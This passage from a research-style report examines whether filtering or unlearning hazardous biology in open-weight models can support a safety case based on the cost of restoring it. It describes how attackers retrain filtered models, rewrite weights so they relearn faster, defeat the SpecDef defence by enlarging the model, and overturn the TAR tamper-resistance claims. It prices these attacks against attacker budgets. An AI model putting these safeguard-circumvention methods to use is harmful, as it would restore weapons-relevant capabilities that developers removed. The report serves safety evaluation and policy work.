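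The result did not extend to more distant relatives. When Wei and colleagues left out a whole genus and retrained on the rest of its family, 1,000 steps reduced the model's uncertainty about the missing papillomaviruses by about 20%, still short of its performance on harmless DNA. For the herpesviruses, even 2,000 steps brought no significant improvement. Maiwald and colleagues found something similar in proteins, where a filter mostly affected the virus families it removed. In both studies, the attacker needed data on fairly close relatives of the target virus, though not on the target itself, so an attacker would still need a dataset, but a smaller one than was removed.

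Wei and colleagues also tested how well Evo 2 could rank mutations in human viruses by their effect. After 2,000 steps of retraining, the rank correlation with laboratory results, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, rose from 0.034 to 0.164. This took 28.9 chip-hours, or about $116, the highest cost in any of these experiments. The resulting ability was modest, but close to that of a protein model whose developers had not filtered out viruses. A cheaper method did almost as well, reaching 0.159 without retraining Evo 2. Wei and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the model's internal activity, using several thousand laboratory measurements. Filtering had made the model bad at expressing this knowledge, but the model had evidently learned much of what it needed from the harmless sequences.

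Neither result shows when Evo 2 had fully recovered, because there is no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with. Harmless DNA may be easier or harder to predict than viral DNA for reasons unrelated to the filter, and the protein model differs from Evo 2 in design as well as data. The $2.90 is therefore the cost of reaching a plausible substitute target. Maiwald and colleagues had to train their own models from scratch to avoid this problem.

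### The costs side by side

The table covers computing only, for one run.

| Study | Model and removed subject | What the retraining achieved | Tokens or steps | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters, hazardous biology, document filter | Disputed: resistance or recovery | 305 million tokens | About $42 |
| *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* | 1.8 billion, medicine, token removal | Matched the reference model | 13 times as many tokens as after unlearning | At most about $1,300 |
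| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million, biology, gradient masking or strict filter | Matched the reference model | 92 million tokens | About $0.46 |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million, biology, unlearning | Matched the reference model | 13 million tokens | About $0.07 |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion, viral proteins, filter | Matched the reference model at predicting sequences | 0.8 to 1.3 billion tokens | $47 to $79 |
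| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion, viral proteins, filter | Matched the reference model at predicting mutation effects | 0.3 to 0.4 billion tokens | $16 to $23 |
| Wei and colleagues | 7 billion, viral DNA, filter | Predicted an unseen species as well as harmless DNA | 50 steps | About $2.90 |
| Wei and colleagues | 7 billion, viral DNA, filter | Came close to an unfiltered protein model on mutations | 2,000 steps | About $116 |

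The rows are not a ranking of methods, because the models differ in size, the subjects differ in breadth, and a recovery criterion that is easy to meet makes any method look weak. The $1,300 is also a ceiling calculated from the cost of training, while the other figures are the costs of actual retraining.

### Does recovery get harder as models grow?

In Maiwald and colleagues' experiments, the dollar cost of restoring removed knowledge rose steeply with model size. Part of the increase arises because larger models need more computation per token. The rest depends on how many tokens the model needs, and the evidence on this conflicts. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports that larger models need a smaller share of their original training to recover. Maiwald and colleagues report that the share grows with size, and they note the contradiction.

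The researchers had expected larger models to recover with fewer tokens, because larger models learn more from each example. The larger models did improve faster per step, but filtering had left them further behind their reference models, and this larger gap outweighed the faster learning.

Converting their compute figures back into tokens shows how strong the evidence is:

| Parameters | Tokens to recover | Share of the original 315 billion |
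|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.26 to 0.39 billion | 0.08% to 0.12% |
| 650 million | 0.92 to 1.05 billion | 0.29% to 0.33% |
| 3 billion | 0.79 to 1.31 billion | 0.25% to 0.42% |

The share clearly rises between the first two sizes. The ranges for 650 million and 3 billion parameters overlap because Maiwald and colleagues tested the largest model at only four points during retraining. The number of tokens may have risen, stayed the same or fallen.

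Much of the contradiction may come from the denominator, which is the amount of original training. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same 315 billion tokens of original training, whereas in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* original training grew in proportion to model size. Suppose a model four times as large needs twice as many tokens to recover. As a share of original training, those tokens double if the original training stayed the same and halve if it also grew fourfold. The protein results fit this explanation. From 150 million to 3 billion parameters, the model grew twentyfold while the tokens needed for recovery grew at most fivefold, so the share would have fallen if the training data had grown in proportion to the model.

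That can't be the whole answer, because small models trained on less data would also have learned less about viruses and had less to recover. The two studies also differ in that one used language and the other proteins, and Maiwald and colleagues used the same learning rate for every model size, which may have suited some of their models better than others.

On either account, the total compute needed for recovery probably rises with model size. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, the largest model took nearly 900 times as much compute to train as the smallest, so the share of training compute needed for recovery would have to fall almost 900-fold before the largest model took less compute to restore than the smallest. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the compute required could plausibly become a substantial obstacle for much larger models.

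The cost for a larger model depends on whether the number of tokens needed for recovery grows with the original training data or stays roughly constant. Suppose a filtered model has 100 billion parameters and was originally trained on 10 trillion tokens. If recovery takes about 0.3% of the original tokens, as it did for the 650-million-parameter protein model, the attacker needs 30 billion tokens and about $60,000 of computing. If it takes about a billion tokens regardless of model size, the computing costs about $2,000. None of these experiments used a filtered model large enough to show which estimate is closer.

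## Can a measured cost be treated as the minimum cost?

Every price in the previous section is an upper limit. When Maiwald and colleagues restored a filtered protein model for $47 to $79, they showed that restoring it costs no more than $79, but somebody with a better method might do it for $5. A safety case needs a lower limit, because C is the minimum cost over all possible attacks.

A single successful attack shows that C is at most what that attack cost. To show that C is at least a million dollars, a developer would have to rule out every cheaper attack, including those that nobody has thought of. A failed relearning test rules out only one method, with one set of settings, at one budget.

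The choice of training settings alone can change the result. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) retrained the strongly filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* and counted the steps it needed to score 60% on the WMDP biology test. The model had reached only 47.6% after 510 steps at one learning rate, but passed 60% after about 126 steps at three times that rate. An experimenter who tried only the lower rate would have reported that the model needs more than 500 steps to reach 60%.

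### Defining the minimum

Rosati and colleagues, a partly different team whose paper on removing information content appeared in October 2026, define this minimum formally. They write θ for the released parameters and θₜ for the parameters after t training updates. An attack A specifies which parameters the attacker trains, how each update adjusts them and how the attacker samples the data. L is the model's average error on the attacker's data, and ε is the error at which the capability counts as restored. The recovery time for one attack is

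τ(θ; A) = the smallest t at which the expected value of L(θₜ) is at most ε,

or infinity if the error never gets that low. For a family of attacks, it is the minimum:

τ(θ) = the smallest τ(θ; A) for any attack A in the family.

Under this definition, a developer has to name the family. A proof about one training algorithm doesn't cover another, and if attackers can alter the weights with little effort before training, the bound has to hold for whichever altered version regains the capability fastest.

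Recovery time still differs from C. It counts updates instead of money, and it uses the error on the attacker's own training data, so a model that has only memorised that data counts as restored.

### Why removing knowledge doesn't guarantee slow recovery

Rosati and colleagues show that no theorem can use the amount of information removed from a model to give a useful minimum number of updates for relearning it. A developer might hope for such a theorem because it seems natural that a model that has never seen any virology must take a long time to learn it. Rosati and colleagues measure information by mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity doesn't help predict another.

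Their example is a model with a single parameter, a. The input X is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the correct answer Y equals X, and the model outputs aX. The developer releases it with a = 0. The output is then 0 for every input, so it carries no information about Y, and the mutual information between the output and Y is exactly zero.

An attacker now trains the model on one or more correct examples. The error on each is half the squared difference between output and answer:

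L(a) = ½(aX − Y)² = ½(aX − X)² = ½(a − 1)²,

since X² is 1 for either input. The slope of this curve is a − 1, which is −1 at the starting point. Gradient descent, the basic training algorithm, subtracts the slope multiplied by the step size. With a step size of 1, the first update gives

a = 0 − 1 × (−1) = 1.

The output now equals the input, so the model is right every time. It contained no information about the task, yet it recovered in one update.

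The same thing can happen after perfect filtering. Suppose the model has a second parameter for a harmless task, and the developer trains only that one, on harmless data. The parameter a never changes, but recovery still takes only one update. So the amount of information the developer removed can't by itself guarantee that recovery takes more than one update.

A relearning test may fail even when the capability is easy to regain. In a variation of the example, the model has two parameters, a and b, and its output is abX. The output is 0 both when a = 0 and b = 1 and when both parameters are 0. One update restores the capability if b starts at 1. If both start at 0, the slope is zero in every direction, so gradient descent never changes the parameters and the test would fail however long it ran. Yet an attacker would only have to set b to 1 by hand and try again.

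Rosati and colleagues found the same pattern in a classifier that sorts news articles by topic, attached to a language model with 160 million parameters. They made 14 versions that gave the same answer to every article and differed only in the scale of one fixed layer. When all were trained at the same learning rate, the fastest recovered after one update, another took about 300, and six had not recovered after 500. For five of those six, a larger learning rate would in theory have reproduced the fastest run exactly.

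Filtering can still slow an attacker down, and Rosati and colleagues don't claim that it's useless, but proving that it does would require further assumptions about how the attacker trains. The argument also doesn't rule out a lower bound on the data an attacker needs. One example is enough in the one-parameter model because one rule covers every case, but no single rule covers a thousand unrelated facts.

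### A retest of the filtered models

Rosati and colleagues then tested the argument on two models that O'Brien and colleagues had released, the strongly filtered one and the unfiltered reference model. They rewrote some of the weights in a way that left every output unchanged but altered how the model responds to training. This took a single pass over those weights and needed no data. They then retrained all the parameters on 1,172 questions from the WMDP biology test, four at a time, which makes 293 updates. They did this three times, with the questions in a different order each time, and kept 100 other questions for testing. The averages were:

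| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Median updates to reach 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

The rewritten filtered model matched the unfiltered one on the training questions. On the held-out questions, which are better evidence of regained knowledge, it closed about three-fifths of the gap. Rewriting the unfiltered model made it look more resistant than the filtered one, although it had been trained on all the biology that the filter removed.

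Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance in *Deep Ignorance* results "simply" from how the weights are written. Their test is too limited to support that. They used plain gradient descent at one learning rate, while most fine-tuning uses algorithms that adjust the step for each parameter separately, and they acknowledge that other algorithms need their own analysis. The runs were also short. Even at a generous 300 tokens per question, each would cost about five cents in computing, so the test can't show what happens in a long attack. They measured accuracy on 100 held-out questions, so each question is worth a percentage point, and accuracy varied by 2 to 5 points between runs. They also never tried rewriting the unfiltered model's weights to speed up its training, and if rewriting helps both models equally, filtering keeps its advantage.

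That missing comparison matters for judging filtering as a method, but much less for a safety case, because the attacker has only the filtered model. With the same retraining budget, a preparation step that needed almost no extra resources raised that model's held-out score by 8.7 points. The effect was larger on BERT-Tiny, a much smaller model that had gone through unlearning. In a single comparison, it needed 280 updates without the preparation and 25 with it. Any cost measured without this kind of preparation may therefore be several times too high.

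Five of the ten people who wrote *Deep Ignorance*, including O'Brien and Casper, had already conceded a related point in an August 2026 survey of open problems. There, Casper and colleagues write that thousands of retraining steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that nobody knows whether developers can build in enough resistance to be a meaningful barrier. That point concerns the absolute cost of retraining, so it doesn't answer the October paper, which disputes whether filtering makes retraining slower at all.

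### Can a developer make training itself slow?

If removing information can't guarantee slow recovery, a developer might try to interfere with training directly. SpecDef, a method built by Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, rewrites a few layers so that the outputs stay almost the same, but ordinary training either makes no progress or wrecks the model. Applying it to ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model takes under 15 seconds. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, SpecDef at sufficient strength stopped retraining at every learning rate they tried, while every earlier defence they tested failed for at least one rate.

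They then proved that an attacker who understands the defence can undo it by enlarging the model. The defence works by making certain quantities in the weights very large. If the largest of these is M, making the model k times larger reduces it to the kth root of M. For example, if M is one million, doubling the model's size reduces it to 1,000, and tripling the size reduces it to 100. The developer can choose a larger M with almost no effort, but squaring M only doubles the model size that the attacker needs.

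An experiment on a model with 360 million parameters agreed with the theory. When the developer made the defence 100 times as strong, the enlargement needed to defeat it rose from about fourfold to about tenfold. At the strongest setting, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7, a nearly threefold increase that would matter little to an attacker who pays a few cents for retraining.

The proof covers a broad class of methods that work by slowing training, under standard assumptions about how the network is built. It doesn't cover the work of finding and supplying missing knowledge, but it rules out the most direct alternative to a guarantee based on information. A developer who wants to claim a minimum cost therefore has to rely on tests and on how well earlier tests have held up.

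### What happens when outsiders test a claim

Measured costs have a poor record as estimates of the minimum. Casper and colleagues observe that papers introducing a defence often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but the best defences withstand only several hundred training steps when other people attack them. These figures can't be compared directly, because one counts examples and the other counts steps, and 300 steps of 32 examples each already use almost 10,000 examples. Individual cases are therefore better evidence.

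The best documented case is TAR, which trains a model against simulated attacks so that real ones won't restore the removed knowledge. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presented it as the first method to withstand the attacks its creators considered. According to *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024), TAR's creators claimed it resisted 5,000 steps of fine-tuning and tested it against 28 attacks. Qi and colleagues repeated three of those attacks on the released model with the original code, running each five times and changing only the random order of the data. In the original tests, two of the three had failed completely and the third had brought the model to about 45% on the WMDP biology test. In the repeats, the best run of each attack brought the model above 60%, close to its score before TAR.

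The original results all fell within the range of the repeated runs, so the TAR evaluation probably just included too few runs of each attack. An attacker can repeat a failed run at little expense. If one run in five succeeds, the attacker needs five runs on average, which makes the attack five times as expensive but doesn't stop it.

Qi and colleagues also found out why some runs failed. TAR made the first few updates far too large, which damaged the model before it could learn. Starting with smaller updates and shrinking them again towards the end made the attack work reliably. For an earlier version of TAR, they raised the model's score from about 25% to over 45% without any retraining, by putting the questions in its usual chat format.

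The later conference abstract by Tamirisa and colleagues (2025) makes a more modest claim of resistance to "hundreds of steps". Even that depends on the retraining settings. When Rosati, Zeng and colleagues retrained a TAR-protected model, it scored 30.7% after 510 steps at their lowest learning rate, but exceeded 60% after about 66 steps at their two highest.

Studies of refusal training support the same conclusion, although they don't involve removed knowledge. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, tested six defences on four models by training for longer. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, although one defence kept harmfulness low on one model. Hossain and colleagues used a program to try 40 combinations of settings for each attack and model. At least one attack worked on each of their 21 models, including five with special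 defences. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that well-known jailbreaks (prompts or similar tricks that get around a model's refusals) worked on models with defences against fine-tuning, so some attackers don't need to retrain anything.

This record should affect how a reviewer reads new claims. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of a model's training data and also used some of them to make medical text less probable, with one such update after every 50 ordinary ones. At about a billion parameters, this model needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to match the unfiltered model, while a model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million.

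Glarou and Jaggi avoided one common mistake by measuring each model's recovery with the learning rate and schedule that worked fastest. But they tested their own method, and results like its twentyfold advantage over filtering have shrunk before. One of their comparisons also suggests that such advantages can shrink. At the model size they tested, filtering single tokens was only about twice as resistant as filtering whole documents, whereas *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found a factor of about nine. This is not a strict replication, because the models differed in size and the filters differed in strictness. By the same formula as before, DETER raised the computing cost of recovery from about 0.2 cents to 4 cents.

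### What can stand in for a proof?

Other industries also certify products they can't prove unbreakable. Qi and colleagues give the example of a home safe with a TL-15 rating, which means it can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating is useful because it specifies the tools and the time.

A developer could make a similar claim about a model, such as "Three outside teams had the full weights and $1 million of computing each. None of them raised the model's score above the danger threshold by fine-tuning, with or without rewriting the weights first." This is weaker than a claim about C, because real attackers can use methods the claim doesn't cover. The safety case should name those methods and treat each as a defeater, a stated reason why the claim might be false despite the evidence. Casper and colleagues list several that researchers have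 tested much less than fine-tuning, such as merging the model with another one. They also note that a filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* could answer questions about biological threats when given a document containing the answer. The cost of retraining is therefore irrelevant for tasks that only need a document.

The teams should work separately and not depend on the developer's approval. Using several teams also shows how far the search has progressed. If the cheapest successful attack costs each of three teams about $2 million, the true minimum may not be far below that. If each team instead succeeds at a tenth of the previous team's cost, they have not yet found the minimum.

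Failed attacks are worth publishing in detail, with the settings, the number of repeats and the score at each point in training. Zloczower and colleagues recommend plotting the result against the attacker's budget, and cite older advice to check whether doubling the effort makes the attack more successful. A score that is still rising when the budget runs out is weak evidence of resistance. A flat curve is better evidence, though the two-parameter model above would also produce one. The testers should also run the same attack on a model whose defence is known to fail. If the attack doesn't work there either, the attack is probably at fault.

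The developer then needs a safety margin between the smallest budget with which an attack has succeeded and the budget in the claim. Past errors give a rough idea of its size. Tripling the learning rate cut the steps needed to restore the filtered *Deep Ignorance* model by at least a factor of four. Rewriting the weights made recovery 11 times faster in BERT-Tiny. For TAR, the claim was 5,000 steps, but Rosati, Zeng and colleagues needed 66, about 75 times fewer, although the steps may not have covered the same amount of text. A tenfold margin would have been too small in two of these cases, and a hundredfold margin would have been enough in all three. But three cases are a small sample, and nobody can calculate the margin needed for methods that have not been thought of yet.

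Large margins make testing expensive. To claim with a hundredfold margin that an attacker with $1 million will fail, a developer would have to show that attacks costing up to $100 million don't work, and few developers would pay for that even once. They could instead test smaller models and extrapolate, but researchers still disagree about how the cost of recovery changes with model size. So far the problem hasn't come up, because successful attacks have been cheap.

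## Can the cost exceed any plausible attacker's budget?

The claim is that every attacker in a named class would have to spend more to restore the capability than that attacker has. In symbols, for every attacker a in the class,

C(a) > B(a),

where C(a) is the reacquisition cost for that attacker and B(a) is the attacker's budget. The cost varies because people start with different things. A virologist already has much of the reading that a programmer would need to collect, while the programmer already knows how to fine-tune a model. Both sides of the inequality include data, skill and time as well as money. Money buys some of these more easily than others, since an attacker can hire a programmer but can't buy a dataset that nobody sells.

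To support the claim, a developer needs a lower bound on C, the cost of regaining the capability, but relearning tests give only upper bounds. The developer also needs a justified ceiling on attackers' budgets and evidence that attackers can't get the same help more cheaply elsewhere. If another source offers that help at a price S, an attacker pays the smaller of C and S, so raising C above S doesn't increase what the attacker has to pay.

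### What attackers can spend

Developers' safety policies rarely say how much money they expect an attacker to have. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve developers' policies. Amazon's policy on biological and similar weapons refers to "a non-subject matter expert", and Google DeepMind's to "low to medium resourced actors". Cohere, Naver and Nvidia describe no attacker at all. Only Magic, an AI coding start-up, gives a dollar figure. Its policy describes a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million of computing on an attack against critical infrastructure. Zhang adds that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek have mostly published no attacker descriptions, although they can't intervene after release.

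Zhang proposes grading attackers on six attributes: technical skill with AI, knowledge of the harmful subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The money tiers are based mainly on what real attackers have spent, in 2026 dollars. The table compares them with the costs of restoring or rebuilding a model.

| Budget | Real operations in this range | Costs in this range |
|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | The stabbing of a British MP in 2010 (at most $75) | Computing for the relearning tests priced earlier (up to about $120) |
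| $1,000 to $50,000 | The attempted bombing of German trains in 2006 | Building a hazardous-biology dataset from nothing (a rough estimate) |
| $50,000 to $1 million | The attacks of September 11, 2001 (about $900,000) | Training a 6.9-billion-parameter *Deep Ignorance* model from scratch ($62,500) |
| $1 million to $10 million | Ransomware campaigns by the Conti group | Training gpt-oss-120b from scratch (about $8.4 million) |
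| Over $10 million | Aum Shinrikyo's sarin programme (about $69 million) | Training a frontier model from scratch |

Attackers in the poorest tier can afford the computing in all of those tests. Adding the cost of a dataset puts the attack in the next tier's budget, but attackers in that tier still aren't rich. Zhang cites a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000.

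Time is no obstacle either. In the data Zhang uses on 272 terrorism cases in the United States, a quarter of the attackers planned for up to 20 days and half for more than about three months. The relearning tests needed at most a day or two of computing on one chip.

Lack of skill might stop more people than lack of money. Zhang puts the ability to change a model's weights in the fourth of five tiers of technical skill, above the ability to build software around a model. One of Zhang's example attackers is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who has a university laboratory, several months and less than $1,000. This person could afford the computing and would know which papers to use, but might not know how to retrain a model.

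Here too, the cost of restoring the capability is limited by the price of training an equivalent model from scratch. OpenAI reports that training gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two gpt-oss models, took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, which at $4 an hour gives the $8.4 million in the table. To keep out an attacker with $1 million, restoring such a model would have to take at least 12% of the original computation. Restoring the largest protein model described earlier took at most 0.42%. At that share, restoring a thoroughly filtered model of this kind would cost about $35,000 in computing. Nobody knows whether the same share applies to a language model so much larger, but it would have to be almost thirty times as high to keep out this attacker.

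The range of plausible attackers also depends on the harm. For known biological weapons, OpenAI's policy focuses on novices, whereas for new ones Anthropic's policy also lists well-resourced groups with expert staff. In February 2026 Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. A developer with that concern can't use the budgets of terrorist plots to estimate the most an attacker could spend.

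### One person can pay for everyone

All these budgets are for attackers who have to retrain the model alone. But if the weights are open, one person can retrain the model and upload the result for everyone else to download. The cost therefore has to exceed the budget of the richest person or organisation willing to restore the model and share it. Sharing would also let the graduate researcher run a restored model without knowing how to restore one.

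People already share models with refusals disabled. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

The person who pays to restore a capability doesn't need a harmful purpose. Wallace and colleagues list several "uncensored" models that anyone can download, including a version of DeepSeek's R1 from the AI search company Perplexity. They also point out that training a model for general science could make it more dangerous as a by-product. A university or drug company might restore a filtered model's knowledge of virology for vaccine research and publish the result, as scientists often do. So the safety case has to count legitimate laboratories as attackers, and some of them can spend millions.

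Hosting sites can delete restored models. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this a significant barrier for many casual malicious users, but say that motivated people can still get copies that others have saved or uploaded elsewhere.

People who restore a model might not share it. Many people want a model that never refuses, but far fewer want one with its virology knowledge restored, and a government that restored a model for a weapons programme would probably keep it secret. To rely on restored models staying private, however, a developer would have to show that nobody with enough money will ever publish one, which seems much harder than estimating what a terrorist can spend.

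Hosted models are different because the attacker has to steal the weights first. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. Anyone who could steal them from a leading developer could almost certainly afford to retrain the model too. Removing the capability would help mainly if the thief leaked the weights to people with less money, and then only until one of them restored the capability and shared the model.

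### Other sources of the same help

If someone has released a similar open model without filtering it, an attacker can use that model instead. S is then the price of downloading it, and filtering the first model better does not raise S. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open ones on prominent benchmarks. A developer who filters an open model should therefore expect an unfiltered one of similar ability before long, unless other developers filter theirs too.

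Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives a simple model of the wait. It concerns developers who withhold a whole model, but the same reasoning applies to withholding part of a model's knowledge. An attacker has several routes to a substitute, such as a competitor's release, a theft or a leak, and uses whichever opens first. If each route has a constant chance of opening per year and the routes are independent, the rates add up:

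λ = λ₁ + λ₂ + …

The average wait is 1/λ years, and the probability that the attacker still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). If a competitor's release takes two years on average (a rate of 0.5 a year) and a leak takes four (0.25), the combined rate is 0.75 and the average wait is 16 months. Even a filter that nobody could undo would make a difference only while the attacker had no substitute, and the probability of that is 47% after one year and 11% after three.

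These rates are invented, and Commey's own are assumptions rather than measurements. The routes may not be independent either, since one discovery could help several developers at once. But the model shows why removal most affects people with few alternatives, including defenders. Commey points out that well-funded attackers may find substitutes sooner than defenders with little money, so a restriction can delay the defenders for longer. If a free AI model loses its virology knowledge, a small public-health laboratory that relies on it might be hindered more than a criminal group would.

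Developers also cite substitutes to argue for releasing a model, on the grounds that it adds little to what people can already do. Researchers call the added danger marginal risk. The argument may justify a release, but it isn't an inability argument, because its premise is that people can already get the dangerous help. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk from successive releases can add up to a large increase.

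### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, published in August 2025, is the most thorough public attempt by a developer to attack its own model as a well-funded adversary would. OpenAI asked whether a retrained gpt-oss-120b would reach OpenAI's High capability level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. It also asked whether the release would add much to what other open models could already do.

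Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. First they rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. For biology, they then trained it to search the web and gave it several public question sets, including WMDP, and private material on hands-on laboratory work. They also used o3, a stronger OpenAI model, to insert mistakes into published laboratory procedures, and trained gpt-oss to find them.

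They tested the result on four sets of biology questions. The comparison with experts uses figures from OpenAI's model card.

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open models | Compared with human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 | Above the 80th percentile of experts (63%), below their consensus answers (80%) |
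| Long answers on making biological weapons | Worse | No clear difference | Above the approximate expert score (20%) |
| Finding errors in published procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 | Below the median expert (42%) |
| Finding errors in unpublished procedures | Worse | Better | Below the 80th percentile of experts (36.4%) |

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four further tests. On average, the retrained model did about as well as o3, and three to five points better than a version of DeepSeek R1 with web access.

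For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In five simulated computer networks, neither model completed an attack without hints. Most failures happened because the model managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up on promising approaches too early, rather than because it lacked hacking knowledge.

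OpenAI's safety advisers judged these results to be below High. The company had also asked SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, which evaluates AI models, to review the method. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they considered most urgent.

The study is good evidence for a different claim, that the model stays too weak to count as High even after a well-funded attacker has retrained it. Wallace and colleagues write that even small open models may reach High if progress continues.

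Removed knowledge had little to do with the result. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss, for which OpenAI had halved several biology datasets, with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI hadn't cut. They first trained o4-mini to stop refusing, so that refusals wouldn't hide its knowledge. They found that halving the datasets had made little difference, and they suggest that attackers may therefore gain little from putting the biology back.

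That is plausible for the halved datasets, since a model trained on half of a large collection may learn most of what it would from the whole. OpenAI had also removed hazardous text with a separate filter, first built for GPT-4o. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that restoring this text might have made the model more capable, but they didn't try it. The study therefore doesn't measure the cost of regaining the removed knowledge, and a safety case based on that cost would need an experiment that restores the text.

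The comparison with other open models had a similar weakness. Wallace and colleagues didn't retrain the competitors, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with them. This strengthens OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss added little, but it also means that the available substitutes were stronger than measured. Those substitutes were also improving quickly. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during the study, and OpenAI found that they had caught up enough that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art.

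### When the data itself is hard to get

The claim is most promising where an attacker can't download the missing data. Casper and colleagues write that it is unclear how much the need for training data can hinder attackers. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose using law to make that need a real obstacle.

They sort biological data into five levels. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data, which would stay unrestricted. Level 1 includes the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells, and level 2 covers data on how animal viruses spread between species. Level 3 covers laboratory measurements of what makes human viruses spread, cause disease or escape immunity. Level 4 covers data on variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than the known natural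 ones.

The controls become stricter at each level. At level 1, the data provider would log each user's access. At levels 3 and 4, researchers would need approval and would send their code to a secure computing environment, which would release only checked results. The environment would also block the export of weights trained on the most hazardous data. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that controlling the data needed for hostile fine-tuning "lessens concerns about releasing models openly".

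If the data restrictions worked, an attacker would have to steal the data or produce it. Zhang estimates that a mobile high-containment laboratory costs $1 million to $10 million and that a full maximum-containment facility costs more. Where the measurements require such a laboratory, restricting the data could raise the cost of regaining the capability from tens of dollars to millions. Some measurements need only a single viral protein, not live virus, and would cost far less.

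The proposal can't do this for knowledge that is already public, because it covers only newly created data. The attackers in the protein and Evo 2 experiments used existing viral data, which would stay public under the rules. Even for new data, the proposal assumes that a model needs laboratory measurements to learn the most dangerous skills, as Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge. Several models already use genetic sequences alone to predict how well viruses will survive and reproduce. If larger models can learn the rest in the same way, attackers won't need the restricted data.

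Data can also leak, and one person can share it with everyone, as with a restored model. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest hidden watermarks and decoy records to expose thieves, but say it is technically difficult to keep a watermark intact when people edit the data. They would lift the restrictions for pathogens causing a major outbreak, and they think the system can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), a related proposal in *Science*, calls for governments to reassess the restrictions regularly. A safety case that relied on the restrictions would therefore have to change whenever they did. It would also be partly a control argument, because it would depend on other institutions watching who uses the data.

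Restricting data helps least with general language models, because much of what a filter removes from a chatbot's training data is in published papers. The proposal mainly concerns specialised biology models. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote it, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that the concern isn't about off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT and Claude. The claim that regaining a capability would cost more than any realistic attacker could spend is therefore most plausible for a biology model whose dangerous abilities depend on measurements that nobody has published yet.

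### Stopping only the less capable attackers

A developer could reply that a filter doesn't have to stop everyone. Many would-be attackers have little money or patience and no experience training models. Bengio and colleagues note that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards from open models, and Wallace and colleagues say that assembling some of their biology datasets probably took more expertise than a novice has. Novices would also gain the most from a model's help, so making the attack even slightly harder could prevent some harm.

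This is a reasonable argument for filtering, but it supports a weaker claim. Commey expresses the effect of safeguards on opportunistic misuse as a fraction δ. If misuse would otherwise be m, what remains is

(1 − δ) × m.

Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers remove the safeguards anyway, so δ applies only to less sophisticated ones. Suppose 100 people a year would try to misuse a model and a filter makes 90 of them give up. The danger probably falls by less than 90%, because the 10 who continue are likely to be the more capable ones.

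Even 90% may be far too little for a safety case. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues limits the yearly probability of a disaster to one in ten million. If the probability without a filter were one in a thousand, the filter would have to reduce it by 99.99%. It would also have to maintain that reduction after someone published a restored copy, which many of the people it had stopped could then download.

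A developer could at least measure the deterrence. Zhang describes trials that compare novices who have access to AI models with novices who have only ordinary internet search. In a similar trial, the developer could filter a harmless subject out of a model, then give volunteers without machine-learning experience $1,000 and a month to restore it. The share who failed would be a rough estimate of δ for people like them, provided that nobody had already put a restored copy online.

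## Can the cost exceed what a deployed agent could spend unnoticed?

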